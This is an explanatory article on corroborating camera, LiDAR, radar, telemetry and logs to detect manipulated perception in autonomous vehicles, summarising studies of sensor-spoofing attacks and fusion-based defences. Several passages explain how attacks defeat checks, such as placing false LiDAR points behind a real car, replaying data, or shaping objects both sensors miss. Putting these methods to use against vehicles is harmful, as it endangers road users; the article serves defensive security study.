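# Checking camera, LiDAR, telemetry and log evidence against one another to detect manipulated perception

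## What corroboration between sensors means and when it counts as evidence

Corroboration between sensors means checking what one source of data indicates about the world against what another indicates. Automated cars, drones and mobile robots carry several kinds of sensor and usually record their own movements and the messages between their components. If someone manipulates one of these sources, the others may still be accurate, and the mismatch can expose the manipulation. Agreement between two sources adds little evidence if a single fault or attacker can mislead both in the same way.

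### What each source measures and how it goes wrong

A modality is a kind of sensing with its own physics. *A Sensor-Centric Survey of Autonomous Driving* (Iqbal, Massoud and Noureldin, 2026) helps in comparing modalities by distinguishing the few quantities a sensor measures directly from those that software infers. A camera measures the light that reaches each pixel. It captures colour, lettering and texture well, but a single camera does not measure distance. Software infers distance from cues such as apparent size, and in unfamiliar lighting it can report a wrong distance with high confidence and no sign of the error. A camera can also miss a lit traffic signal, because LED lamps pulse and a short exposure may fall in the dark part of the cycle.

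LiDAR measures distance by timing the round trip, τ, of each laser pulse. The range is R = cτ/2, where c is the speed of light, so a pulse that returns after one microsecond has hit a surface about 150 metres away. Together, the measurements form a set of 3D points called a point cloud. Fog, rain and snow weaken the pulses or scatter them back early. Mirror-like surfaces can deflect a pulse completely, so that the sensor records no range and the map is faulty (Matos, Bernardino and colleagues, 2024, *A Survey on Sensor Failures in Autonomous Vehicles*). Radar uses radio waves to measure both the range and relative speed of objects. It works in fog and darkness, but it measures their angle only coarsely, and waves that bounce off several surfaces can make it detect objects that do not exist.

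Other sensors measure the machine's own position and motion. A satellite-positioning receiver computes its location from its distances to at least four satellites. Tall buildings reflect the signals and distort the result, and a receiver may accept a counterfeit signal as real. Inertial sensors measure acceleration and rotation. They need no outside signal, but software must add up their readings over time to get a position, so small errors accumulate. A constant acceleration error of 0.01 metres per second squared grows into a position error of 18 metres after one minute.

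Telemetry is the stream of measurements that a machine makes of its own state, such as speed, steering angle, rotation and motor commands. Much of it comes from encoders, devices that track the position and speed of moving parts such as the steering wheel, the motor and the brake. A wheel encoder counts turns, so it gives the wrong speed when the wheel slips. A log is a stored, time-stamped record of events, messages or measurements, not another sensor. It contains whatever the software recorded, including any errors in the original data, and a wrong clock, a gap or later editing can introduce new ones. Investigators therefore care about provenance, a record of where data came from and what has happened to it since.

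No two of these sources record exactly the same thing, and a fair comparison has to allow for that. An ultrasonic parking sensor reaches about two metres, so it cannot register a lorry 100 metres away. Matos and colleagues class this as a limitation rather than a failure, and it should not count as disagreement with the camera. Iqbal and colleagues calculate that an error of one degree in the angle between a camera and a LiDAR shifts an object sideways by 1.75 metres at a range of 100 metres. If two sensors' clocks differ by a tenth of a second, a car travelling at 30 metres per second appears three metres out of place. Any check therefore needs a tolerance, and a manipulation smaller than the tolerance will go undetected.

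### Combining readings and testing them

Sensor fusion combines data from several sensors into one estimate of the world. A consistency check tests whether data from two or more sources could all be true of the same world. The two are easy to confuse because they use the same inputs, but a system can fuse data without checking it for consistency.

Suppose a LiDAR puts an obstacle 20 metres ahead with a standard error of 1 metre, and a camera puts it at 30 metres with a standard error of 2 metres. The textbook way to fuse them weights each reading by the inverse of its variance, so the LiDAR gets four times the camera's weight:

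(4 × 20 + 1 × 30) / 5 = 22 metres

The variance of the fused estimate is 1 / (1/1 + 1/4) = 0.8, which gives a standard error of about 0.9 metres. The system therefore assigns less uncertainty to this position than to either sensor's reading, even though neither sensor reported it. The variance would be the same if the two readings had matched perfectly, because the formula does not include the distance between them.

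A consistency check computes the residual, which is the difference between a source's reading and the value predicted from the other evidence. Here the residual is 10 metres. Ordinary errors of the stated size would produce residuals with a standard deviation of √(1 + 4), or about 2.2 metres. Ten metres is about 4.5 times that, far too large to attribute to noise. Many fusion systems run a test like this and discard outlying readings before combining the rest.

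Where a system lacks such a test, or sets it loosely, one corrupted sensor can determine the result. *SoK* (Xiao, Zhu and colleagues, 2025), short for "systematization of knowledge", a type of survey common in computer security, describes two studies in which this happened. In one, false data in a single sensor altered the orientation estimate of a system that fuses a gyroscope, an accelerometer and a magnetometer. In the other, on automated driving, the satellite position came to dominate the fused location when both the LiDAR and the inertial sensors were highly uncertain.

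How much evidence a check can compare depends on when the system fuses its sensor data. Early fusion combines raw or lightly processed data before object detection, for example by projecting each LiDAR point onto the camera image so that some pixels gain a measured distance. Feature-level (or mid-level) fusion runs each sensor's data through its own neural network and merges the intermediate results, often on a grid that represents the scene from above. In late fusion, each sensor has a complete detection pipeline, and the system combines their independent predictions (*Integrating Multi-Modal Sensors*, 2025). *SoK* (Khan, Islam and Hasan, 2026) gives a typical rule for matching these predictions. The system projects the LiDAR's 3D box into the camera image, divides the area where it overlaps the camera's box by the total area the two boxes cover, and treats the two detections as one object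 if the ratio exceeds a threshold.

Late fusion is the most convenient of these for verification, since it leaves two lists of objects that a program can compare line by line. Early fusion allows finer geometric tests but depends on very accurate alignment. Feature-level fusion produces a single list, so a designer who wants to know what the camera alone would have found has to keep a separate camera output. *Adversarial Robustness of Camera-Radar Sensor Fusion for Autonomous Driving* (2026) nevertheless finds that most recent camera-radar models use feature-level fusion. *Principles of Robot Autonomy* (2026) calls no level universally best, but recommends feature-level fusion inside a vehicle, late-level outputs for sharing between vehicles, and an early-level path only where the safety case requires one. Those recommendations are based on accuracy and bandwidth, and a designer who also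 cares about detecting manipulation might reasonably weigh the options differently.

### A conflict does not name the culprit

If a camera shows a clear road and a LiDAR shows a wall, something is wrong, but the conflict alone doesn't show which sensor to distrust. *Fault Detection, Isolation, Identification and Recovery (FDIIR) Methods for Automotive Perception Sensors* (Goelles, Schlager and Muckenhuber, 2020) divides fault handling into four steps, and the same division applies to manipulation. Detection establishes that there is a problem, isolation finds the component responsible, identification determines the nature of the fault, and recovery restores usable perception. A good detector may not help with isolation, because isolation requires more trustworthy sources or some outside reason to trust one sensor over the other.

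A conflict between sensors does not show that anyone caused it deliberately. Feng, Zhang and colleagues (2026), in *From bits to atoms*, a survey of safety in robots and other physical AI systems, point out that a hostile laser pulse and an unlucky reflection can trigger the same perception failure. The difference may not matter much for the car's immediate behaviour, since slowing down is a sensible response to either, but it matters a good deal to an investigator afterwards and to an operator deciding whether to clean a lens or report an attack.

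### Four kinds of manipulation

Manipulations enter at different points between the world and the machine's decision, and the point of entry determines which other sources remain independent.

Spoofing means feeding a sensor or receiver a false signal that it processes as real. The data may then show a cluster of points where there is no object, miss a real object, or give a position that drifts away from the true one. The same signal usually doesn't affect a sensor of another modality, and sometimes it doesn't affect a second sensor of the same type either. Xiao and colleagues note that different models of inertial sensor usually have different resonant frequencies, which makes it difficult to disturb them all at once. But the same survey notes that electrical interference conducted through the system's wiring can reach every redundant sensor, so redundancy is no defence in that case. This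 is an example of a common cause, which is one fault or manipulation that makes several sources wrong in the same way.

Sensors accurately measure deceptive objects, such as a patterned sticker or an oddly shaped box, but the recognition software draws the wrong conclusion from the measurement. Xiao and colleagues exclude such objects from their survey because the objects exploit no weakness in the sensor. A second type of sensor helps if the object appears ordinary in that sensor's data, but someone can design an object that misleads the software on both sensors' data.

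When an attacker compromises sensor software, the sensor measures correctly but the data are changed afterwards. Feng and colleagues divide a robot into four layers: the physical layer of sensors and motors; the system layer of device drivers, communication buses and middleware, the software that passes messages between components; the algorithms that perceive and plan; and the cloud services behind them. An intruder in the system layer can alter, delay or withhold a sensor's data stream. Camera and LiDAR work on different physical principles, but this offers less protection here than it appears to, because a single computer may relay both streams, along with the telemetry and the log.

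In collaborative perception, vehicles or roadside units share sensor data, intermediate features or detected objects, and some of these partners may be dishonest. A receiving vehicle can check a message's cryptographic signature to verify who sent it. Iqbal and colleagues stress that authentication does not establish truth, because a compromised or faulty sender can broadcast a plausible but wrong account under a valid signature. The receiver therefore needs to compare the content with its own sensor data.

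### How much a second detection is worth

A likelihood ratio measures how strongly a piece of evidence supports a hypothesis. It is the probability of the evidence if the hypothesis is true, divided by its probability if the hypothesis is false. If a sensor reports an obstacle 90% of the time when there is one and 1% of the time when there is none, a detection has a likelihood ratio of 0.90 / 0.01 = 90. By Bayes' rule, the detection multiplies the odds that an obstacle is there by 90.

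If a second sensor has the same error rates as the first and its errors are independent, the likelihood ratios multiply, so two detections together have a ratio of 90 × 90 = 8,100.

Now suppose the errors are linked, so that the second sensor repeats half of the first sensor's false detections but still detects real obstacles 90% of the time. Once the first sensor has reported an obstacle, a second detection has a likelihood ratio of only 0.90 / 0.50 = 1.8, and the combined ratio is 90 × 1.8 = 162. An engineer who tests the second sensor alone may see no change, because its overall false-detection rate can still be 1%. The linked errors show up only in tests that record when the two sensors fail together.

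The difference is large enough to change a decision. Suppose the chance of an obstacle at a given spot is 1 in 1,000 before any detection.

| Evidence | Likelihood ratio | Probability of a real obstacle |
|---|---|---|
| One detection | 90 | about 8% |
| Two detections, independent errors | 8,100 | about 89% |
| Two detections, half of false ones repeated | 162 | about 14% |

A source that always copied the first one would have a likelihood ratio of exactly 1 and add no evidence. Copying can be hard to notice. For example, if the LiDAR software writes "obstacle detected" to a log, that entry only repeats the LiDAR's detection.

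These error rates describe ordinary driving, and deliberate manipulation changes them. The 1% figure does not apply during an attack by someone who can produce false LiDAR objects at will. The relevant figure is then the chance that a manipulation which fools the first sensor also fools the second. If that chance is one half, the second detection is again worth 1.8. If it is one in a hundred, the second detection is worth 90 and provides nearly all the evidence. Xiao and colleagues state explicitly that cross-verification assumes some of the sensors remain uncompromised. Data from normal driving cannot establish that assumption. Support for it has to come from analysing what the sensors share (wiring, software, a clock, a blind spot) and from tests against an adaptive attacker, one who knows the check and shapes the manipulation to pass it.

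A system also needs a rule for when only one sensor detects something. With the independent sensors above, requiring both detections cuts the false obstacle rate to 0.01%, but the car then registers only 81% of real obstacles. Accepting either detection raises the share of real obstacles registered to 99% and the false obstacle rate to nearly 2%. An attacker who corrupts one sensor can hide a real obstacle under the first rule or invent one under the second. A consistency check can avoid this trade-off by treating the mismatch itself as information, so the car can respond cautiously while it gathers more data.

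### The cost of false alarms

Researchers usually judge a check by its true-positive rate, the share of manipulated cases it flags, and its false-positive rate, the share of honest cases it flags by mistake. A check that runs ten times a second runs 36,000 times an hour, so even a false-positive rate of 0.1% produces 36 false alarms an hour. If a real manipulation occurred once in 10,000 hours of driving (a made-up and perhaps pessimistic figure), the check would raise 360,000 false alarms for each real event. Reducing false alarms to one in 100 hours would require a false-positive rate of about 1 in 3.6 million.

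Requiring several failed checks in a row before raising an alarm reduces false alarms, but by less than multiplying the probabilities of the individual failures suggests. False failures tend to persist, because a misaligned camera is still misaligned a tenth of a second later. If they were independent, three in a row would occur about once in 28,000 hours. If each instead has a 50% chance of being followed by another, a system that requires three in a row still produces about nine false alarms an hour. The requirement also delays the response by 0.2 seconds, in which a car at 30 metres per second travels six metres.

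A published false-positive rate means little without the number of checks per hour and some account of how errors cluster. The acceptable number of false alarms depends on what an alarm does. Dozens an hour can be acceptable if each only adds a log entry for later review, but almost none are acceptable if each triggers emergency braking.

### What researchers have tested under fusion

Zhang, Luo and colleagues (2025), in *SoK*, reviewed 121 papers from 2015 to 2025 on sensor attacks against self-driving cars, ground robots and drones, and on defences against those attacks. For each attack, they traced how an error would have to travel from the sensor through perception, localization (the machine's estimate of its own position), planning and control before it could cause physical harm. Throughout the analysis, they considered the injected error's precision, meaning how exactly the attacker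 controls it, and its continuity, meaning how reliably the attacker can sustain it from one frame to the next. The tracing was manual and qualitative. Two experts traced each attack independently and then reconciled their versions, and 15 outside researchers reviewed a sample.

The survey sorts defences into seven classes by the point at which they stop an error from spreading:

| Class of defence | How it works | Limits |
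|---|---|---|
| Hardware and raw signals | Hardens the sensor or screens its signal | Protects one modality; stronger attackers may adapt |
| Fusion for perception | Combines camera, LiDAR and radar to find objects | An adaptive attacker can bias the joint estimate |
| Fusion for localization | Combines satellite, inertial and LiDAR data to find position | As for perception |
| More robust AI models | Trains or redesigns the recognition software | Many techniques lack a formal guarantee |
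| Consistency checks | Look for violations of spatial, temporal or contextual relations | Depend on a lack of precision or continuity in the attack |
| Control software | Monitors and repairs unsafe plans and commands | Weak against subtle manipulation |
| Collaboration between machines | Compares data from several vehicles | Depends on communication quality and on whom to trust |

Corroboration, as used here, covers most of the survey's fifth and seventh classes. The match is inexact because some of the survey's consistency checks use only one sensor, such as a test of whether LiDAR points obey the rules of occlusion. According to the survey, consistency checks are most effective outdoors, where a scene has many features to compare.

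Of the 59 attacks on object detection or localization in its catalogue, researchers had evaluated only 4, or about 7%, under sensor fusion. Most published success rates therefore describe attacks on a single-sensor pipeline and do not measure success against a vehicle that combines several sensors. Zhang and colleagues observe that an attack that removes an object from the LiDAR data fails if the camera still detects the object.

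Fusion would not necessarily have stopped the other 55. The survey also describes attacks designed to defeat fusion, including one that manipulates only the LiDAR and still dominates the fused result. The count covers only what researchers chose to test, so it can't be used to estimate how often attacks succeed on the road. Testing an attack against fusion also doesn't show whether a consistency check would detect it. An attack could shift the fused estimate while leaving a large, obvious residual, or it could fail to shift the estimate and go unnoticed. Zhang and colleagues say they did not treat stealthiness systematically. They also left out network attacks on connected vehicles (the category that covers dishonest partners) and end-to-end driving systems, in which a single neural network turns sensor data into driving.

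A later survey of a different sample points to the same gap. Khan and colleagues examined 48 studies of attacks on automated vehicles' perception and found only 6 that interfered at the fusion stage, against 41 that manipulated the sensor input. They count 16 studies that propose a multi-sensor defence, but object that such papers often include no experiment showing that the recommended fusion would catch the weakness they had just demonstrated.

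## Camera against LiDAR: an object moved along the line of sight

A camera and a LiDAR facing the same stretch of road should detect the same objects in the same directions. Comparing them exposes a false LiDAR object where the image shows empty road. The comparison is much less effective when the false object lies on the line from the camera to a real car, because a single image shows an object's direction far better than its distance.

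### From a laser point to a pixel

A program takes two steps to find where a LiDAR point falls in an image. It first converts the point from the LiDAR's coordinates to the camera's, using the known rotation R and offset t between the two devices:

p(camera) = R · p(LiDAR) + t

The result places the point X metres to the right of the camera's axis, Y metres below it and Z metres ahead. The program then computes the pixel position (u, v):

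u = u₀ + f · X / Z

v = v₀ + f · Y / Z

Here f is the camera's focal length in pixels, and (u₀, v₀) is the pixel on the camera's axis. With a focal length of 720 pixels, a point 2 metres to the right, 1 metre down and 20 metres ahead appears 72 pixels to the right of (u₀, v₀) and 36 pixels below it. A point 4 metres to the right, 2 metres down and 40 metres ahead appears at the same pixel. Dividing by Z discards the distance, so all points on a straight line from the camera appear at the same place in the image.

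To apply the overlap rule described earlier, the program projects the eight corners of the LiDAR's 3D box and takes the smallest rectangle that contains them. An object detected by one sensor with no match from the other counts as a conflict, unless the other sensor could not have detected it.

A designer can add such a comparison without building a new detector. *VaLID* (2024), a late-fusion method that verifies detections, performs competitively even with generic camera detectors not trained on the dataset in question. However, it is designed to improve accuracy, and a method that removes accidental false detections may do little against deliberate ones.

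### Liu and Park's three comparisons

Liu and Park (2021), in *Seeing is Not Always Believing*, designed a check called LIFE specifically to detect manipulated or faulty perception. It assumes a car with a central LiDAR and stereo cameras, which are pairs of cameras that view the same scene from slightly different positions. According to Hallyburton, Liu and colleagues (2021), in *Security Analysis of Camera-LiDAR Fusion Against Black-Box Attacks on Autonomous Vehicles*, LIFE makes three comparisons:

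1. It projects the LiDAR's detections into the image and matches them with the camera's detections.
2. It picks out a small set of distinctive points in the camera data, works out their 3D positions, and looks for a LiDAR point at each one.
3. It uses a trained model to predict what a sensor should record next, and compares the prediction with the actual data.

Liu and Park tested LIFE on LiDAR data and stereo images that they altered using what Hallyburton and colleagues call naive spoofing. This kind of attack adds false data to one sensor's output without regard to what the other shows. LIFE suits that case well because a car that exists only in the point cloud has no counterpart in the image.

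Liu and Park also acknowledged a common failure, in which LIFE cannot detect a false object because most of its points lie behind a real object or very near it. The first comparison finds a real car in the right part of the image and accepts the match. The second comparison could in principle expose the wrong distance, because stereo cameras measure distance, but it tests only a few points and may test none where the false ones lie.

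### False objects in the cone behind a real one

Hallyburton and colleagues examined this weakness in a much larger study. Extending the camera's rectangle around a car outwards into space produces a frustum, a pyramid-shaped volume with its tip at the camera. LiDAR points anywhere in that volume project into the same rectangle, whether they are on the car, 5 metres in front of it or 20 metres behind it.

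The LiDAR usually sits a little apart from the camera, so a point that moves along a laser beam shifts slightly in the image, but too little to help much. If the two devices are 0.3 metres apart, moving a point from 25 to 32 metres away shifts it by about 2 pixels, while the car is about 43 pixels tall.

Hallyburton and colleagues studied eight perception systems. Three used LiDAR alone (PointPillars, PointRCNN and PIXOR) and five combined it with a camera (Frustum PointNet, Frustum ConvNet, AVOD, EPNet and Baidu's Apollo driving software). The researchers first tried naive spoofing, which often succeeded against the LiDAR-only systems at close range. Against three of the camera-LiDAR systems, it generally succeeded less than 5% of the time, even though none of the three had a special defence. EPNet was more vulnerable, and the researchers suspect this was because of its high error rate.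 Nearly 40% of its detections on unmanipulated data were false.

They then simulated more than 75 million cases of false points within the frustum of a real car, on every system except Apollo. The simulations used KITTI, a public dataset of driving recordings with synchronized camera and LiDAR data. The number of false points ranged from 2 to 200, and their position from 10 metres in front of the car to 30 metres behind it. For nearly 100% of cars between 15 and 40 metres away, at least one combination of number and position produced a false object. For every system except EPNet, some combination also made the real car disappear from the output in about half the cases at 35 metres.

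These percentages count the cars for which at least one manipulation worked, so an attacker who had to choose one combination in advance would succeed less often. Even so, the smallest number of false points that worked was modest, generally averaging under 20.

In one example, a real car 25 metres away had produced 238 LiDAR points, and the researchers added only 20 false points around a position 7 metres behind it. Frustum PointNet then reported a car at the false position and none at the true one. The study calls this a translation, because the car seems to have moved. Frustum PointNet allows only one 3D object for each camera detection, so it could not report the real car as well once it had accepted the false position.

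Driving software normally uses a tracker rather than acting on a single frame. The tracker links detections over time and predicts where each object will be next. Hallyburton and colleagues used a Kalman filter, a standard tracker that rejects a new detection if it is too far from the prediction. They set the limit at the 99% level, which in one dimension would accept anything within about 2.6 standard deviations of the prediction.

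In one case, ten false detections inserted over two seconds seemed to accelerate towards the victim's car. The tracker accepted eight of them and predicted a collision just over a second away. In a second case, five frames of gradually shifted points made a car in front seem to pull away, although it was travelling at the same speed as the victim's car. An adaptive cruise control that relied on this track would speed up.

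The tracker failed because each false detection it accepted moved its next prediction towards the attacker's chosen path. *Temporal Consistency Checks to Detect LiDAR Spoofing Attacks on Autonomous Vehicle Perception* (2021) proposes a related LiDAR-only test that compares detected objects with those expected from motion. Such tests should work better against objects that appear suddenly or jump than against objects that drift gradually.

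In a simulator, false points in front of a real car led Apollo to brake hard and stop in its lane. The researchers also produced the effect on a physical LiDAR, but only while the sensor and the source of the false signal were both stationary. They did not show that it works against a moving car, the case that matters most on the road. The 2021 results are therefore stronger evidence of a weakness in the perception software than of a practical roadside threat.

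### Why LiDAR-only checks missed it

Some defences check the point cloud for physical impossibilities without using a camera. CARLO rejects a detected object if many laser pulses seem to have passed through it. Shadow-Catcher examines the region behind the object, where a solid body should block the LiDAR and leave a shadow. SVF changes the detector by adding a score for how well each point fits the view from the front.

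Hallyburton and colleagues had to rebuild all three, since no source code was available, and tested each on nearly 25,000 frustum cases.

| Defence | Systems | Frustum manipulations that still succeeded |
|---|---|---|
| CARLO | Three LiDAR-only, four camera-LiDAR | 92.3% to 100% |
| SVF | A retrained PointPillars | 90.3% |
| Shadow-Catcher | Four camera-LiDAR | 57.8% to 90.5% |

CARLO failed because the real car had already blocked most of the pulses that would have passed through the false object. Shadow-Catcher caught more of the manipulations, but it also rejected between 64% and 97% of real objects on those four systems, which makes it unusable in that form. The results originally reported for it were much better. Hallyburton and colleagues attribute the gap to the original tests' use of hand-labelled object boxes instead of a detector's noisier output, and to settings tuned on the test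 data.

All the false points in these defence tests were 5 to 16 metres behind the real car, so the table has no figures for a false object in front of the real car. CARLO might do better in that case, because the pulses that reach the real car would seem to pass through the false object first.

Like any rule that deletes suspicious objects, CARLO can also let an attacker delete real ones. If the attacker adds false points behind a real car, pulses appear to have passed through the car, and CARLO may reject it as false. At 50 metres, this worked in at least 40% of cases.

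LIFE's results are less certain because Hallyburton and colleagues did not run it. They argued from its design and from the failure that Liu and Park had described. The project's web page, Duke University's *Security Analysis of Camera-LiDAR Fusion for Autonomous Vehicles*, rightly lists LIFE separately from the three defences the group tested.

### What apparent size reveals

An image does contain some information about distance. An object of height H at distance Z has an image height of

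h = f · H / Z

In a camera with a focal length of 720 pixels, a car 1.5 metres high spans 108 pixels at 10 metres and 54 pixels at 20 metres. If the LiDAR places a car at 20 metres and its camera image is 108 pixels tall, the car would have to be 108 × 20 / 720 = 3 metres high. Few cars are that tall, so the LiDAR distance is probably wrong.

This test requires at least a rough estimate of the object's true height. Suppose the program uses a height range of 1.4 to 1.9 metres for cars. A car that appears 108 pixels tall in the image could then be anywhere from 9.3 to 12.7 metres away. The program would reject a LiDAR distance of 20 metres and accept one of 12.

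The frustum study's example, in which a car is moved from 25 to 32 metres, is close to the limit of what a size check can detect. A car 1.5 metres high spans about 43 pixels at 25 metres, and the same image at 32 metres would imply a height of 1.92 metres, which is tall for a car but normal for a van. Software might catch the false distance if it can tell a car from a van, but probably not if it labels both as "vehicle". At longer range, even a large displacement can go undetected, because moving the same car from 50 to 60 metres implies a height of only 1.8 metres.

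The usual overlap rule also works as a crude size test, provided the LiDAR software draws a full-sized box around the false points. A box at k times the true distance appears 1/k as tall and 1/k as wide in the image, so if it lies inside the camera's rectangle, the overlap ratio is 1/k². A threshold of one half therefore accepts any false distance up to 1.41 times the true one. It rejects a car moved from 10 to 20 metres, which gives a ratio of 0.25, but accepts one moved from 25 to 32 metres, which gives 0.61.

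The point where a car's tyres meet the road gives another distance estimate, which doesn't require the car's height. If the camera is 1.5 metres above a flat road, a contact point 20 metres away appears 54 pixels below the horizon. But braking tips the camera forward, and a tilt of one degree moves the image by about 13 pixels. If uncorrected, the tilt could put the estimated distance anywhere from 16 to 26 metres. Hills cause similar errors.

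### Two remedies for compromised sensor software

Hallyburton, Zhang and colleagues later studied manipulation of the sensor data instead of the laser signal (*What Would Trojans Do?*, 2023). They assumed that a Trojan, a malicious change hidden in a sensor's hardware or software, let an attacker alter that one sensor's output but nothing else in the car.

A LiDAR sends its measurements in packets with a fixed format, and the receiving computer already knows the angle of each measurement. The attacker can therefore change the distances but has almost no freedom to change the angles. Every altered point stays on its original line of sight, where a single camera is least able to detect the change.

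The researchers also found that common fusion software relies heavily on LiDAR. In EagerMOT, a tracker that combines camera and LiDAR detections, adding random errors of 100 pixels to the camera's detections made little difference, but errors of half a metre in the LiDAR's detections made tracking much worse. The camera has so little influence on the result that it can do little to correct a wrong one.

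The first remedy for this imbalance is a data-asymmetry monitor. A tracker commonly keeps a score L for each object, the logarithm of the odds that the object is real. The score rises when a detection matches the prediction. When a sensor misses an object it should have detected, the score changes by log(1 − P), where P is the sensor's normal probability of detection.

Suppose a false LiDAR object gains 3 points in each frame, and the camera, which normally detects 90% of objects, finds nothing. Each missed detection lowers the score by about 2.3, since ln(0.1) ≈ −2.3, so the combined score still rises by 0.7 per frame. If it starts at zero, it reaches 7 after ten frames, which corresponds to a probability above 99.9% that the object is real, even though the camera never detected it.

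The monitor keeps a separate score for each sensor as well as the combined score. It accepts an object only if the combined score is high enough and the gap between the sensors' scores is small enough. In this example the LiDAR's score would be 30 and the camera's −23, a gap of 53, which would presumably exceed any sensible limit.

This rule works poorly against an object moved along the line of sight, because the tracker assigns the camera's detection of the real car to the false LiDAR object. Both scores then rise, and no gap opens between them. The rule may also reject real objects that only one sensor can detect, such as a pedestrian on a dark road.

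The second remedy, track-to-track fusion, gives the camera its own estimate of distance. A neural network estimates each object's 3D position from a single image, using cues such as size and context. The system tracks objects from the camera and the LiDAR separately, then matches the two sets of tracks by 3D position. It combines matched tracks by covariance intersection, a method that does not assume the errors in the two estimates are independent. A false car at 20 metres no longer matches a camera track at 10 metres, even though both lie in the same direction.

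### What the remedies gained

Hallyburton and colleagues tested four designs on 36 scenes from KITTI and 135 from nuScenes, another public driving dataset. They manipulated the LiDAR data in five ways: inserting a false object, replaying earlier data forwards, replaying it backwards, removing an object, and moving an object along the line of sight. The table gives the share of scenes in which each manipulation made the software classify a safe situation as dangerous, with the figure for KITTI first and nuScenes second.

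| Manipulation | LiDAR only | Ordinary fusion | Fusion with monitor | Track-to-track fusion |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| False object | 97% / 100% | 56% / 36% | 25% / 22% | 3% / 2% |
| Forward replay | 33% / 31% | 44% / 31% | 28% / 17% | 8% / 2% |
| Reverse replay | 36% / 32% | 44% / 23% | 17% / 14% | 14% / 2% |
| Object removed | 5% / 5% | 5% / 14% | 5% / 4% | 0% / 3% |
| Object moved along line of sight | 65% / 67% | 60% / 57% | 35% / 41% | 0% / 1% |

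On KITTI, the monitor more than halved the effect of a false object, but more than a third of scenes remained vulnerable to an object moved along the line of sight. Track-to-track fusion almost eliminated false dangers of that kind. These results fit the geometry, since of the two methods only track-to-track fusion compares distances.

Reverse replay was surprisingly hard for both remedies to handle. On a straight road, a car's recent path looks much the same backwards as forwards in the image, so old LiDAR data can still line up with the current camera data. In a separate simulator test with camera-LiDAR fusion, reverse replay caused Apollo to hit a stopped car.

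The paper's introduction is more favourable than its detailed results. According to the introduction, false-object manipulations have a success rate under 20% against the monitor, but the table gives 25% and 22%. The introduction also gives a rate of safety-critical incidents below 5% for all attacks under track-to-track fusion, but the KITTI figures for the two replays are 8% and 14%. With only 36 KITTI scenes, 14% is about five scenes, so small differences between designs mean little.

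### What the remedies still miss

The safety scores count only false dangers, not cases where the software judges a dangerous situation safe. Removing an object scores low because it is unlikely to create a false danger, even though it could cause a crash.

The attack increased missed tracks, which are real objects that the software fails to follow, more under track-to-track fusion than under ordinary fusion. In the paper's tests on KITTI, when an attacker moved an object along the line of sight, track-to-track fusion missed 0.41 more tracks per frame than in normal operation, while ordinary fusion missed 0.28 more. Track-to-track fusion no longer reported a car in the wrong place, but it often failed to report the real car at all.

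The monitor had a similar drawback when the attacker removed an object from the LiDAR data. Ordinary fusion missed only 0.06 extra tracks per frame, presumably because the camera's detections maintained the tracks. With the monitor, the system missed 0.42, close to the 0.49 missed by the system with no camera. The monitor treated objects supported only by the camera as suspicious and discarded them, which removed most of the protection the camera had provided.

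Both remedies fail here because they treat a mismatch as a sign that someone has added a false object to one sensor's data. A mismatch can also mean that someone has removed a real object. Telling the two apart requires further evidence, such as a scene graph, which records how the objects in a scene relate to one another. A more cautious design might keep the unmatched object as a possible hazard and slow down, though it would sometimes brake unnecessarily.

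Track-to-track fusion also missed somewhat more real objects when there was no manipulation, because its single-camera estimates are less reliable than LiDAR estimates. The attacker in these tests used fixed settings and did not adapt to the defence. An adaptive attacker could keep the shift in the object's apparent distance within the camera error that the system must allow for, which may be several metres for an object 50 metres away.

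### Measuring distance with more cameras

Stereo cameras can narrow that margin without assumptions about an object's height. The same object appears at slightly different positions in the two images, and the difference, called the disparity, is

d = f · B / Z

where B is the distance between the cameras. With a focal length of 720 pixels and cameras half a metre apart, the disparity is 36 pixels at 10 metres and 18 pixels at 20 metres, so a false distance in that range should be obvious. At 50 metres the disparity is only 7.2 pixels, and an error of one pixel either way gives a distance anywhere from 44 to 58 metres.

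The cameras also have to cover every relevant direction. eeNews Europe's *attack strategy fools lidar sensors on driverless cars* reports that the frustum researchers think complete protection would need several sets of stereo cameras around the vehicle. They suggest using data shared by nearby cars as an alternative.

*Detecting and Identifying Optical Signal Attacks on Autonomous Driving Systems* (2021) tested a denser comparison on KITTI data from one LiDAR and three cameras. The scheme compares disparity within three groups of three sensors, two that include the LiDAR and one that contains only cameras. In unmanipulated data, the errors from all three comparisons stayed within set limits. The detection rate for a manipulated LiDAR depended on the width of the false signal.

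The pattern of errors can also indicate which sensor is corrupted. If a corrupted sensor disturbs every comparison that includes it, a corrupted LiDAR should disturb two comparisons and leave the camera-only one intact, while corrupting the one camera that belongs to all three groups should disturb all three. The scheme assumes that at most one sensor is under attack. If an attacker corrupted the LiDAR and one of the other cameras in ways that did not match, all three comparisons could fail, and the scheme would wrongly identify the shared camera as the corrupted sensor.

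## When camera and LiDAR agree on something false

A consistency check detects mismatches, so it can fail completely when camera and LiDAR are wrong in the same way. Both may miss a real object, or both may report one that does not exist. Researchers have tested the first case with specially shaped objects and the second with matching false data.

### One object that both sensors miss

*Invisible for both Camera and LiDAR* (Cao, Wang and colleagues, 2021) describes MSF-ADV, a method that alters the shapes of ordinary objects by a few centimetres so that recognition software fails to detect them. An object's shape affects both its LiDAR points and its appearance in the camera image, so a single altered object can cause errors in the processing of both sensors' data. Because the shape is chosen to cause both errors together, the second sensor's failure to detect an object is almost no evidence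 that nothing is there.

The researchers tested perception software from Apollo and from Autoware.AI, an open-source driving system. Both run separate neural networks on the camera and LiDAR data, then combine the results using fixed rules. The researchers paired each of two LiDAR networks with each of two camera networks, for four combinations. They digitally placed a traffic cone, a bench or a child's toy car 7 metres ahead of the vehicle, using 100 KITTI scenes for each type of object. The software detected the unaltered object in every scene.

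Cao and colleagues counted an attack as successful only if both the camera and LiDAR networks missed the altered object. Both missed the cone and the bench in every scene, and the toy car in 91% to 97% of scenes, depending on which networks were paired. Because the missed objects were in neither network's list of detections, no rule for combining the lists could have recovered them, and a check comparing the lists would have found no conflict.

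Random shape changes of a similar size hid the cone in only 8% of scenes, so ordinary damage doesn't explain the result. The researchers assumed that the attacker knew the perception software in full, but toy cars designed for one combination also worked against the others about 75% of the time.

The physical tests were more limited. Cao and colleagues drove a car with a LiDAR around a 75-centimetre cube. The LiDAR network detected an ordinary cube in 84 of 99 frames and the altered one in 1 of 108. They then lost access to the car, so they tested the camera and LiDAR together on a 1:6.67-scale model road. The software detected an ordinary cone at 19 of 20 positions, but both networks missed the altered one at 18.

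With an older LiDAR network, the camera and LiDAR both missed the altered cone at 17 of the 20 positions. That combination had also missed the ordinary cone at 4 positions, so the altered shape may not have caused some of those misses. It missed the altered cone at 14 of the 16 positions where it had detected the ordinary one.

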